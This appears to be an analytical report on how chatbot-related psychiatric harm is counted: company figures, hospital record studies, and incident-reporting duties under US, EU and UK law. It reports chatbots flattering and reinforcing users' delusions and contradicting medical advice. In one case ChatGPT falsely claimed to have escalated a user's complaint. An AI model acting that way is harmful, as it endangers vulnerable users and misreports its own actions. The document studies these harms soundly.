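The companies also have reasons to prefer some results to others. OpenAI chose the definitions, the sample and the publication date, and announced its figures alongside a claim that bad replies had fallen by 65% to 80%. Two months earlier, Adam Raine's parents had sued the company. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that earlier in October the head of ChatGPT had told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure ever, and that a linked memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by year's end. These circumstances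 give outsiders good reason to want to check the figures, though they don't show that the figures are wrong.

The incentives can also discourage honest counting. Imagine two companies whose users are equally likely to become psychotic. One company's detector finds 90% of cases and the other's finds half, and neither raises false alarms. The first company would report a rate 1.8 times as high and look more dangerous, even though it was better at finding people who needed help. A third company that never looked would have no rate to report. When OpenAI published its counts, it drew headlines about a "staggering mental health crisis", while competitors that published nothing avoided them.

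A company can also change its rate by changing its definitions. OpenAI says that its estimates may change materially as it refines its taxonomies and methods, and that future measurements may not be comparable with past ones. A fall from 0.07% to 0.04%, for example, could then reflect a new definition rather than a smaller share of users in distress. OpenAI could show how much a new definition changes the rate by applying the old and new definitions to the same sample of conversations and publishing both results.

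For *Announcing Transluce's Mental Health Evaluation* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce, an independent evaluator, anonymised information about how real users talk to their chatbots about mental health. Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations with 77 chatbot versions and used this information to make the conversations more realistic. It found that newer models respond much better to obvious crises but still sometimes struggle with creative writing and role-play about suicide. This compares chatbots more fairly than their makers' own tests do, because every model faced the same evaluator. But the users were simulated, so the evaluation could not check whether 0.07% of real users show signs of psychosis or mania.

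## Searching psychiatric records for chatbot-related psychosis

OpenAI counted users whose messages seemed to show signs of psychosis, but it had no diagnoses. Psychiatric services have diagnoses, along with notes in which staff sometimes mention what a patient was doing before falling ill. Two research groups, one in Denmark and one in Tennessee, have searched such notes for mentions of chatbots. This is active surveillance, but the researchers could find only what clinicians had chosen to write down, so their counts have some of the same gaps as spontaneous reports.

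### 126 patients in Denmark

Sidse Godske Olsen, Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen and Søren Dinesen Østergaard searched the records of the public psychiatric service for the Central Denmark Region, which has about 1.4 million residents. Staff there wrote more than ten million notes on nearly 54,000 patients between September 2022 and June 2025. The researchers looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings such as "ChatGBT" (Petrova, 2026, in *AI and mental health*). They got the misspellings by asking ChatGPT how people mistype its name.

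The search found 181 notes about 126 patients. Olsen and Reinecke-Tellefsen read them independently and discussed any disagreements until they reached a consensus. They judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 patients:

- Delusions worsened in 11.
- Six had worse suicidal thoughts or asked a chatbot about ways to injure themselves.
- Five with eating disorders used chatbots to fixate on calories.
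- The rest included people with mania and people with obsessive-compulsive disorder who used chatbots compulsively for relief from intrusive thoughts.

*Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) gives the 38 patients' median age as 28. The Danish researchers stress that they did not show that chatbots caused any of the harm, since these patients were already ill and might have got worse anyway. The OECD monitor's entry on their study omits this caution, and its software-generated explanation states that chatbot use "directly led" to worsening illness.

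The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their symptoms or easing loneliness, and another 20 who used them for practical tasks. These counts are not a reliable measure of whether chatbots help more patients than they harm, because psychiatrists have more reason to record a worsening delusion than help with an everyday task.

The 126 patients are probably a small fraction of the Danish patients who used chatbots. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* cites a Dutch study of 771 adults with a past or present mental health condition, 38% of whom had talked to generative AI about psychological complaints. The same share of the Danish patients would be about 20,000 people. Even 5%, the share of American students in an early 2024 survey who had sought mental health support from AI, would be 2,700.

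### 28 cases at Vanderbilt

Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center searched their records after seeing more patients with delusions related to AI, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). A hospital that had seen no such patients would have had less reason to search, so Vanderbilt's rate may be higher than elsewhere.

In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched for AI-related keywords in the progress notes of 215,712 patients who received mental health care between 1 December 2022 and 15 April 2026. They kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder and discarded accidental keyword matches, which left 73 patients. Two raters sorted these patients into three groups. The "AI psychosis" group had psychosis that chatbot use had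 worsened. The second group had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use, and the third had used AI for something neutral, such as finding recipes.

| | AI psychosis | Delusions about AI, no recorded use | Neutral use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 28 | 28 | 17 |
| Median age | 27.5 | 36.5 | 29 |
| In a first psychotic episode | 17 (61%) | 8 (29%) | 3 (18%) |
| Earlier psychiatric hospital stay | 16 (57%) | 22 (79%) | 14 (82%) |
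| History of psychiatric medication | 25 (89%) | 24 (86%) | 16 (94%) |

The raters agreed 86.1% of the time, and a third researcher settled the other cases. If both raters used the three categories in roughly the final proportions, they would agree about 35% of the time by chance, and kappa would be about 0.79. That is well above the kappa of 0.52 for delusions in the Human Line Project's reports, perhaps because clinicians' notes are clearer than answers on a web form.

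Raters can agree with each other and still misclassify patients if the notes are incomplete. The first two groups differ in whether a clinician recorded that the patient had used a chatbot. If half of the 28 patients with delusions about AI had been using a chatbot in a way that worsened their illness, the number of AI psychosis cases would rise from 28 to 42.

Bergson and colleagues also classified the chatbot's role in each of the 28 cases. In 18, it was an amplifier, worsening existing symptoms. In three, it was a catalyst, bringing on new symptoms in a previously healthy person. In six, it was the object of the delusion. No case fitted the "coauthor" category, in which user and chatbot develop a harmful story together, and one fitted no category. The raters agreed on 83.3% of these judgements. The six cases in which the chatbot was the object of the delusion are the weakest evidence of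 harm, because a person who is becoming psychotic may build a delusion around whatever technology is at hand.

Seventeen of the 28 patients were in a first psychotic episode, but the chatbot was a catalyst in only three cases. Both figures can be right because patients in a first psychotic episode may have been ill before. Sixteen of the 28 had previously been in a psychiatric hospital, so at least five of the 17 must have been. Symptoms can also build up for months before anyone diagnoses psychosis, which gives a chatbot time to amplify them.

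Bergson and colleagues suggest that people in the early phase of psychosis are especially vulnerable. That is plausible, but differences in note-taking could produce the same pattern. Doctors ask newly psychotic patients at length about the preceding weeks, while harmless chatbot use, such as asking for recipes, is more likely to be noted for patients whom staff have seen for years. A fairer comparison would include first-episode patients who used chatbots without trouble, but their doctors may never have recorded that use.

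### Comparing 0.013% with 0.07%

The 28 cases are 0.013% of the 215,712 patients. Bergson and colleagues write that this figure "converges with" OpenAI's 0.07%. These two figures and the Danish rate (38 of about 54,000 patients) each measure something different.

| Source | What the figure counts | Among | Period | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Possible signs of psychosis or mania in messages | ChatGPT users | 1 week | 0.07% |
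| Bergson and colleagues | Psychosis that chatbot use worsened | Mental health patients | 40 months | 0.013% |
| Olsen and colleagues | Any possible psychiatric harm from a chatbot | Psychiatric patients | 34 months | 0.07% |

The Danish rate equals OpenAI's to two decimal places only by coincidence. The Danish rate includes eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and would be 0.02% if it counted only delusions.

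The difference in period matters most. The Vanderbilt study lasted 176 weeks. If each of the 28 episodes lasted four weeks, which is an assumption, the share of patients in such an episode in an average week would be:

(28 × 4) / (215,712 × 176) ≈ 0.0003%

That is about 240 times lower than OpenAI's weekly rate. The gap does not show that either figure is wrong, because OpenAI counted people whether or not ChatGPT had made them worse, and the Vanderbilt notes surely miss many cases. *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) misreports OpenAI's weekly figure as a monthly one.

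The Vanderbilt denominator is unclear. Bergson and colleagues describe the 0.013% as a share of people receiving mental health care, but later as "conditional on" a diagnosis of psychosis. Only the first description fits the figures, since 28 of 215,712 patients is 0.013%. If 5% of those patients had a psychotic disorder, the rate among them would be 28 in about 10,800, or 0.26%, which is twenty times as high.

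### GPT-4o and the growth in users

Twenty-four of the 28 cases first appeared in the notes after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Bergson and colleagues point out that this timing coincides with the model's documented sycophancy, but add that their design cannot establish causation. The abstract of an earlier version, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, included the same observation about timing without that caveat.

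The period after the release makes up 57% of the study. If cases had occurred at a constant rate, about 16 of the 28 would have fallen in it, and chance would rarely turn 16 into 24. But the number of people using chatbots was far from constant. Mengesha and colleagues' estimates imply an average of about 53 million weekly American users in 2024 and 157 million in 2025. Suppose that the number had risen steadily from almost nothing in December 2022 to their figure of 34 million in January 2024, and that it stayed at their December 2025 figure of 243 million until the study ended. Multiplying users by months gives:

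- Before GPT-4o: about 400 million user-months.
- After GPT-4o: about 3,200 million user-months.
- Share after the release: 3,200/3,600 ≈ 89%.
- Expected cases after the release: 0.89 × 28 ≈ 25.

Growth in use could therefore account for all 24 cases, even if GPT-4o was no more dangerous than earlier models. This calculation is rough because Vanderbilt's patients may not have taken up chatbots at the national rate. GPT-4o may still have been more dangerous. If it had doubled the risk per user, about 26 of the 28 cases would be expected after its release, and 28 cases are too few to distinguish 26 from 24.

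The release date is also a poor marker of exposure. ChatGPT appears by name in the notes for only 15 of the 28 cases. The sycophantic update came in April 2025, almost a year after GPT-4o's release, and GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o that August, eight months before the study ended. A better test would check whether cases per user rose in spring 2025 and fell after August. It would need the date each patient's symptoms began, not just the date of the note, and many more cases than one hospital is likely to have.

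### What patients mention and clinicians write down

A search of psychiatric records can find a case only if the patient or a relative told the clinician about the chatbot, unprompted or when asked, and the clinician wrote it down. Many patients probably never mention it. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025. About 19% had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. Of those, 63.3% had told nobody, and only 16.4% had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or physician. People who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health were more likely to have used a chatbot this way, but no more likely to have told anyone about it.

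Patients may also disclose that they use a chatbot but not what they discuss with it, as *The Parallel Consultation* describes in some reported cases of psychosis. A clinician might then write only "uses ChatGPT", and a later rater would have to classify the use as neutral.

Publicity can affect what the records show. The Danish notes show a clear rise over time in harmful chatbot use, but Østergaard says in Aarhus University's *New research* that part of the rise is probably due to greater awareness among staff. He also believes that the cases found are only a small fraction of the total. Both claims are probably right, which makes the trend hard to interpret.

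By counting neutral mentions of chatbots too, researchers could partly check whether staff had simply become more likely to write about them. If so, notes about patients using chatbots for recipes and homework should have increased as fast as notes linking chatbots to delusions. The check would fail if news stories had led clinicians to ask about chatbots only when a patient was deluded, much as New Zealand's television bulletins increased reports of the symptoms they named.

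In January 2026 The New York Times published the best-known collection of clinicians' experiences, with accounts from more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists. Becker's Behavioral Health summarises the accounts as overwhelmingly negative, although clinicians also described patients who used chatbots to practise skills or as a non-judgemental sounding board. One psychologist at Vanderbilt reported seven patients in a year, some with no history of mental illness, whose delusions had escalated after long conversations with AI.

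Those seven may be among the 28 cases in the Vanderbilt study. Julia Sheffield, a Vanderbilt psychologist and co-author, had given the Times an interview, which she discusses in Shrinks Rap's *Can AI Bots Cause Delusions?* The newspaper survey and the record search should therefore not count as independent findings.

Another clinician in the Times survey, a forensic psychiatrist in California, said that chatbots had intensified the delusions of two of about 30 people she had evaluated in a year after violent felony charges. That is 7%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 22%. Courts send people for such evaluations because they may be mentally ill, so the figure can't be used to estimate violence among chatbot users in general.

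Larger surveys measure how many clinicians have patients who use AI, not how many patients it harms. In an American Psychological Association survey of more than 1,200 psychologists, 77% said their patients were using AI, according to Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI*. That figure counts a psychologist with one such patient the same as one with fifty.

### Asking every patient

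The simplest improvement would be to ask all patients about chatbots and record the answer in a fixed field. At present, a record that does not mention chatbots could mean that the patient never used one or that nobody asked. A field with the options "yes", "no" and "not asked" would distinguish these cases and show how many patients use chatbots without apparent harm.

Some clinicians have started to work out what to ask patients about their chatbot use. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, Shah and Morrin (2026) suggest asking which models a patient uses, for what purpose, how often and with what effect. The questions should also cover other possible causes, since their patient was a man in his thirties whose mania followed drug use, and whose chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradict medical advice. *The AWARE Framework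 for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI* also covers the patient's attachment to the chatbot and the effect on daily functioning.

*Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* describes how a German outpatient clinic spent six months collecting data on chatbot use from consecutive patients seeking psychotherapy, which shows that asking patients systematically is feasible. Because the clinic took patients consecutively, clinicians did not choose whom to ask based on their suspicions. A frightening news story therefore could not change who entered the data, though it could still change what patients said.

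### A code for use, not for a diagnosis

A recorded answer is easy to find within one hospital, but large monitoring systems such as Sentinel rely on insurance claims, which contain standard codes rather than free text. Researchers could use these systems to study chatbots only if clinicians had a code for chatbot use.

A code for "AI psychosis" would be contentious. JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results*, based on 97 responses from early 2026, found that most respondents rejected it as a separate diagnosis, though they took the concerns behind it seriously. Such a code would also require each doctor to decide whether the chatbot was involved, which is the question researchers want to answer. A code for heavy chatbot use would avoid both problems. Doctors already code tobacco use this way, without claiming it caused the patient's illness, and researchers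 can then compare illness in smokers and non-smokers.

The code would be useful only if doctors applied it to healthy users as well as deluded ones. Researchers would also have to check a sample against the full notes, as the RotaShield cohort study did.

### Comparing users with non-users

Neither record study can show whether chatbot users are more likely to become psychotic, because neither has a group of non-users. Even Vanderbilt's comparison groups consist entirely of patients whose notes mention AI.

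Once routine questions are in place, a hospital could run a case-control study like the one for RotaShield. Researchers would ask every patient with a first psychotic episode about chatbot use before the symptoms began, and ask similar people without psychosis the same questions. If 60% of the comparison group had used a chatbot and use raised the odds of psychosis by 50%, about 69% of the patients with psychosis would have used one. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 420 people in each group, so several hospitals would probably need to cooperate. Asking only whether someone had ever used a chatbot could also hide a strong effect of heavy use, as the equivalent question nearly did for RotaShield.

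The order of events would still be hard to establish. Sheffield told Psychiatric News that people in the early stages of psychosis are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them, and that this makes them vulnerable to AI. If so, heavy use would be more common among psychotic patients even if it did no harm. Months later, patients and relatives would struggle to remember whether the long conversations or the strange beliefs came first.

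Chat logs could settle some of these cases. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a plan by researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, and Stanford to compare patients' logs with their treatment records. The study would combine conversations, which the Danish and Vanderbilt notes lacked, with diagnoses, which were missing from the donated logs that Moore and colleagues studied.

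### Deaths outside psychiatric care

People who die by suicide without having seen a psychiatrist do not appear in psychiatric notes, but a coroner or medical examiner may investigate their deaths. At an English inquest in 2026, the coroner, Christopher Wilkinson, had read the questions a man had asked ChatGPT before his death. Patient Safety Learning (2026) reports that Wilkinson voiced concern about AI but felt unable to act because its scope was growing.

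American researchers can study such deaths in larger numbers through the National Violent Death Reporting System, which collects written summaries of suicides from police and coroners' or medical examiners' reports. *Characterizing Online Activities Contributing to Suicide Mortality among Youth* (2025) sorted the online activities in these summaries into 12 themes. Although the study was not about chatbots, researchers could use the same method to look for them. They would find only the cases in which an investigator had opened the dead person's phone or computer and thought the conversations worth mentioning.

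## What the law requires companies to report

OpenAI published its counts of distressed users voluntarily and could stop at any time, but the law requires drug companies to report certain reactions. If an American company made the migraine drug in the earlier example, it would have 15 calendar days to report the woman's mania to the FDA, provided the reaction was serious and not listed in the drug's official information. "Serious" includes death, a threat to life, hospital admission and lasting disability.

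The company must send the report even if it believes the drug was not responsible. It covers milder or already listed reactions in periodic reports, sent quarterly for the first three years after approval and yearly after that. It also tells the FDA each year how much of the drug it has distributed, which gives a rough denominator. The report form has a space for the drug's batch number. The public can search the reports, but without the narratives.

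These rules cover only the cases that a company learns about, so they do not eliminate underreporting. But if they applied to chatbots, a company that received a customer support email from a mother whose son was in hospital with mania would have 15 days to report the case. No American law imposes that duty for an ordinary chatbot. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they monitor companion chatbots for harm to children, but that was a single inquiry, not a continuing duty to report.

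### California's count of crisis referrals

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires operators of companion chatbots to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, starting on 1 July 2027. They must state how many times they referred a user to a crisis service in the preceding calendar year and describe their protocols for handling suicidal thoughts. The office will publish the data on its website.

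The law defines a companion chatbot as one that can give human-like responses, meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It excludes bots used only for customer service or productivity, video game characters that cannot discuss subjects such as self-harm, and simple voice assistants.

ChatGPT can act as a companion, though it was not designed mainly for that. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026), lawyers at the firm ZwillGen, think the definition is likely to cover some general-purpose chatbots. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026) names ChatGPT and Gemini as products that can be companions. But according to the same analysis, SB 243 covers only platforms that offer more than one chatbot. OpenAI could then argue that ChatGPT is a single chatbot, and an opponent could point to the many custom versions in its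 GPT Store. Whether SB 243 covers ChatGPT matters because about two-thirds of the Human Line Project's 185 reports involved it.

*Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that companies have also sought definitions in state laws that would exempt some of their key products.

Even for a chatbot that the law clearly covers, the number of referrals is hard to interpret. For example, a company might improve its detector while fewer of its users talk about suicide.

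| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide | 10,000 | 8,000 |
| Share that the detector finds | 40% | 90% |
| Referrals reported to the state | 4,000 | 7,200 |
| Conversations with no referral | 6,000 | 800 |

The published count rises by 80%, even though there is less suicidal talk and far fewer users go without a helpline number. If a company's detector broke down, its count would fall, which would look like an improvement. The count also includes repeat notices, so one user who sees the notice 30 times adds as much as 30 users who each see it once.

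Under the law, the report "shall include only the information listed", and the list does not include the number of users or conversations. Companies therefore cannot include a denominator for calculating referral rates in the report, though they could publish one elsewhere. The law also does not specify whether to count referrals worldwide or only in California, so two companies' totals may not be comparable.

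The law also requires companies to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" but does not require them to report the measurements. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) points out that the law defines neither "evidence-based" nor "suicidal ideation". Two companies could therefore use very different thresholds and both believe they were complying.

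A company need not report a referral from 1 January 2026 to the state until at least 18 months later, and it may have replaced the model several times by then. The report does not have to identify the model involved. The count also excludes users who become psychotic without mentioning suicide or self-harm, even if they spend a month in hospital.

Enforcement may be weak too. SB 243 lets people sue if a violation injures them, but it would be hard to prove that a missing statistic had injured anyone. The law sets no separate fine for failing to report, although public prosecutors might be able to sue under California's general law on unfair business practices.

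### What the earlier draft would have counted

An earlier version of SB 243 would have required more. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243* (2025) describes the July 2025 version, which would have required operators to report how often they detected suicidal ideation in users and how often the chatbot brought up suicide with a user. Independent auditors would have checked whether operators complied, and operators would have published a summary of the results.

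The count of users' suicidal thoughts would have had the same flaw as the count of referrals, because a better detector would have raised it. The other count would have been more useful, though it would still have needed a denominator. It covered the chatbot's conduct, so a company that reduced the behaviour could have expected its number to fall if use and detection stayed the same.

A coalition of trade groups, including TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed the draft. They argued that general-purpose chatbots are less likely than character bots to deceive or harm people, and that reports and audits would be expensive without making users much safer. They also objected to letting individuals sue, because a small technical fault could expose a company to claims.

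The committee replied that people had formed intense attachments to general-purpose chatbots as well. It noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already detected suicidal thoughts, and it assumed they already counted the alerts. It argued that audits would stop companies from "grading their own homework".

The committee's reply on cost is convincing for the counts, since software that displays a helpline number can easily log each display. Audits are more expensive, but OpenAI's failure to publish its classifier's error rate shows why an outside check would be valuable. The trade groups had a better case on benefits, because the state could have learned little from a bare total of suicidal messages about whether a chatbot was becoming safer.

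The final law dropped both counts and the audits, but kept the broad definition and the right to sue.

A later bill would have restored part of what was lost. According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026), operators would have had to report every "credible crisis expression" they detected, including threats to other people, and what they did after pausing a conversation. They would not have had to report what happened to users afterwards. The bill passed the Assembly, but its author cancelled the final Senate committee hearing in June 2026.

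### New duties when a child is harmed

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Adam's Law on 10 September 2026. It is named after Adam Raine, and OpenAI supported it, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). Most of its duties begin on 1 July 2027 and protect users under 18.

The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) comes closer than SB 243 to dealing with actual injuries. If an operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot, it must tell a parent where practicable. It must also keep conversations that show self-harm, or a risk of it, for at least three years in an exportable form. A researcher or coroner with legal access could then see what the chatbot had written.

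But the operator does not have to tell the state. If the law had been in force when Adam Raine died, OpenAI would have had to preserve the relevant conversations once it knew of the death and its connection to ChatGPT. No public body would have received a report from the company, and the death would not have entered any official count.

Adam's Law also creates two channels for complaints. Operators that allow children must let other people, such as a teacher or doctor, report incidents involving a risk to a child, but the operators need not pass these reports on. The Attorney General must also set up a system by 1 January 2028 for consumers to complain about companion chatbots. The law doesn't limit this second system to harm to children, so it could become the nearest American equivalent of a Yellow Card for chatbots. But the law doesn't require questions about dates, diagnoses or model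 versions, or the publication of any results, so this will depend on the complaint form and the staff who run the system.

The law also brings back independent audits, with the first due by 1 January 2029 and others every two years. Auditors check whether an operator has followed the law and do not count how many children were harmed. The public will see a high-level summary, but any full report the Attorney General obtains stays confidential. A group representing start-ups objected to the bill's cost, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119*. The final version exempts companies with annual revenue under $500 million from the audits until 2032, which could leave out smaller companion services.

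### Similar counts in other states

MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists eleven states that had enacted companion chatbot laws by mid-2026. These laws focus mostly on warnings, age limits and crisis protocols. New York's law, in force since 5 November 2025, requires operators to detect suicidal users and refer them to help (Orrick, *2026 State Chatbot Laws*, 2026), but it does not require a yearly count.

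Oregon and Washington have copied California's approach in laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. Operators in both states must publish their protocols and the number of referrals each year (Morgan Lewis, *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions*, 2026). Oregon operators must post the figures on their own websites by 31 December (Oregon Legislature, *SB 1546 B Staff Measure Summary*).

The figures from California, Oregon and Washington may not be comparable. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison Chart Chatbot Laws* (2026) notes that Oregon defines companion chatbots by how they behave and allows more exceptions, while California and Washington define them by what they can do. The same product could therefore appear in California's data but not in Oregon's.

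### Would Europe require a report of a psychotic episode?

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to drug law because it requires reports of individual injuries. It defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
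- serious harm to property or the environment

If a woman in Lyon talked to ChatGPT for weeks, became convinced that it had chosen her for a mission, and spent a month in a psychiatric hospital, that would probably count as serious harm to her health. A three-week delusion without a hospital stay, like Allan Brooks's, would be harder to classify.

Article 73 of the Act requires companies to report most serious incidents within 15 days and deaths within 10 days, but only for "high-risk" systems. These are mainly systems for listed uses such as recruitment, education and policing, and AI in certain regulated products. The duty was originally set to apply from 2 August 2026. In September 2025 the European Commission published draft guidance on serious incidents, and in November it proposed postponing the high-risk rules to as late as December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for regulated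 products. The date and the guidance make little difference to the woman in Lyon, because an ordinary conversation with a general-purpose chatbot isn't one of the listed uses.

Her case could instead fall under Article 55, which covers providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk". Since August 2025 these companies have had to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Commission's power to fine them was due to start a year later. Under a voluntary Code of Practice that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, serious incidents explicitly include serious harm to mental health. Companies have 15 days to report it, or 10 for a death, and must identify the model.

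So OpenAI might have to report the episode, but two conditions make this unlikely. The company would first have to learn that the woman was in hospital, which she might never mention in her messages. It would then have to find at least a reasonable likelihood that its model had led to the harm. If she had a history of psychosis, or had stopped sleeping before the long conversations began, the company could plausibly conclude that the illness came first.

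Drug law leaves that judgement to investigators who can compare many cases, whereas under the European rules the company makes part of it before anyone else sees the case. If every company dismissed its ambiguous cases one at a time, regulators could miss a pattern that would be obvious across all of them.

Because the duties are divided, a small companion service that runs on another company's model may have no duty under either article, even though it receives the complaints. Mengesha and colleagues add that reports under the two articles go to different authorities, and nobody has to combine or publish them. A report about the woman in Lyon would therefore not directly help an outside researcher.

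### Laws aimed at catastrophes

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also require developers of the most powerful models to report incidents, but they were written for disasters. SB 53 covers events such as the theft of a model that leads to injury, loss of control over a model, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means a risk that a single incident, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

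If a thousand users became psychotic in separate conversations, their cases would not count as a single incident, and flattering a deluded person is not one of the listed routes. A rare psychological harm could therefore affect far more than 50 people without a company having to report it. The RAISE Act, which applies from 2027, has a similarly narrow purpose.

These laws would also be of little use to outside researchers. Under California's *SB 53*, companies send their reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the law exempts those reports from public-records requests. A count of hospital admissions does not need the same secrecy as a report that describes how to steal a model.

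### When a chatbot is a medical device

Chatbots that are medical devices are already covered by a reporting system similar to the one for drugs. In the United States and Britain, whether a chatbot is a medical device depends largely on the manufacturer's intended purpose for it. An app sold to treat depression can be a device, while a general chatbot that millions of people use to talk about depression usually is not. If a user of each had the same conversation with the same underlying model and harm followed, only the company selling the device would have to report it.

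In the United States, device manufacturers have 30 calendar days to tell the FDA about a death or serious injury that their product may have caused or contributed to. The deadline is five working days when urgent action is needed to prevent substantial harm. The FDA publishes individual reports in a searchable database called MAUDE. A possible contribution is enough to require a report, so a manufacturer could not ignore a case just because the patient had been ill before.

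The American definition of a serious injury is narrower for devices than for drugs. The device definition requires a threat to life, permanent impairment, or treatment to prevent permanent impairment, so a hospital stay is not enough by itself. A manic episode that ended in full recovery might not qualify.

The system also covers almost no chatbots. Mengesha and colleagues found that, as of May 2026, the FDA had not approved any AI chatbot to diagnose, treat or cure a mental disorder. Adam's Law may make device status more important. It requires operators to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from diagnosing or treating children, unless the chatbot is designed for that and the FDA regulates it as a device.

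Britain tightened its medical device rules in June 2025. Manufacturers now have 15 days to report most serious incidents to the MHRA, 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious decline in health, and two days for a serious threat to public health. Hospital admission generally counts as a serious incident, so a British manufacturer might have to report an episode that an American one could leave out. Patients can also report a device through the Yellow Card scheme. The scheme doesn't clearly cover someone who became ill after using ChatGPT for companionship, because OpenAI does not sell it as a treatment.

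### The duties side by side

In this table, "outcome data" means information about what happened to an injured person.

| Duty | Trigger | Deadline | Outcome data | Denominator | Model or product version | Public access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drug makers | Serious reaction not in the official information | 15 days | Yes | Amount distributed, yearly | Batch number, if known | Yes, without narratives |
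| California SB 243 | Crisis referral | Yearly from July 2027 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Oregon and Washington laws | Crisis referral | Yearly, under laws in force from 2027 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Adam's Law | Operator knows that its chatbot led to a child's death or serious self-harm | As soon as practicable, to a parent only | Not reported to the state | No | Not specified | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident with a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 for a death | Yes | No | System identified | No duty to publish |
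| EU AI Act, Article 55, and Code of Practice | Serious incident with a systemic-risk model | 15 days for harm to health; 10 for a death | Yes | No | Yes | No duty to publish |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Catastrophes and a few other events | No | Not specified | Reports exempt from records requests |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53 | 72 hours | As for SB 53 | No | Not specified | No duty to publish reports |
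| US device makers | Death or serious injury the device may have contributed to | 30 days; 5 working days if urgent | Yes | Not in individual reports | Yes, if known | Yes, in MAUDE |
| British device makers | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a public health threat | Yes | Not in individual reports | Yes | Mainly safety notices |

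## What a surveillance system for chatbots would need

None of these duties would give researchers both an account of what happened to injured users and the number of people who used the product. Psychiatrists and AI researchers have proposed systems that would come closer. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*, suggested a central platform inspired by the Yellow Card scheme, where users, teachers and therapists could report new kinds of harm. Three of the nine authors work at Microsoft AI or Google DeepMind, and two at the UK's AI Security Institute. Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026), in *An Echo Chamber of One*, want regulators to adapt existing schemes such as the Yellow Card. They argue that clinicians see the patients but not how the model works, companies see the conversations but lack clinical training, and regulators could act but have no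 data.

Moore and colleagues, who studied the donated chat logs, ask companies to share anonymised data on adverse events with independent researchers and health authorities, including borderline cases in which someone's use looked worrying but led to no reported harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) compares reporting systems in nine American industries, from aviation to pesticides. It describes the choices designers must make, such as who receives the reports and whether reporting is compulsory, but does not weigh a system's costs against its benefits.

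The proposals include little about how many cases would occur by chance or which users to compare. A system that got these wrong could collect thousands of true reports without showing whether a chatbot was dangerous or just had many users.

### Who reports, and what the form asks

Anyone should be able to report a case, because different people usually hold different facts about it. Suppose a man enters hospital convinced that a chatbot has chosen him for a mission. His sister knows when he stopped sleeping, his psychiatrist knows the diagnosis, and only the company knows which model he was using. Wei and Heim describe a similar problem with pesticides, where American agencies gather information from farm workers, poison control centres, doctors and laboratories.

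Au Yeung and colleagues want companies to give users and families an accessible way to report harm. The form should be outside the chat window, because relatives may not have an account and because ChatGPT falsely told Allan Brooks that it had escalated his complaint. People who report harm should give their names in confidence so that investigators can send them follow-up questions. Company employees who fear for their jobs could reasonably stay anonymous.

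Wei and Heim note that the burden of filing puts people off, so the form should require only the equivalent of a Yellow Card's four minimum details. The company or a clinician could complete many of the optional fields later.

| Field | Why investigators need it | Who is likely to know |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The model can change while the product's name stays the same | Company, from the dates |
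| Memory setting | Memory can carry a delusion from one conversation into the next | Company or user |
| Dates of first use, heavy use and first symptoms | To establish which came first | Chat logs and relatives |
| Hours of use, including at night | To separate heavy from casual use and detect lost sleep | Company |
| Earlier illness, drug use and recent stress | To identify other possible causes | Clinician |
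| Outcome | To judge severity and apply the case definition | Clinician or relative |
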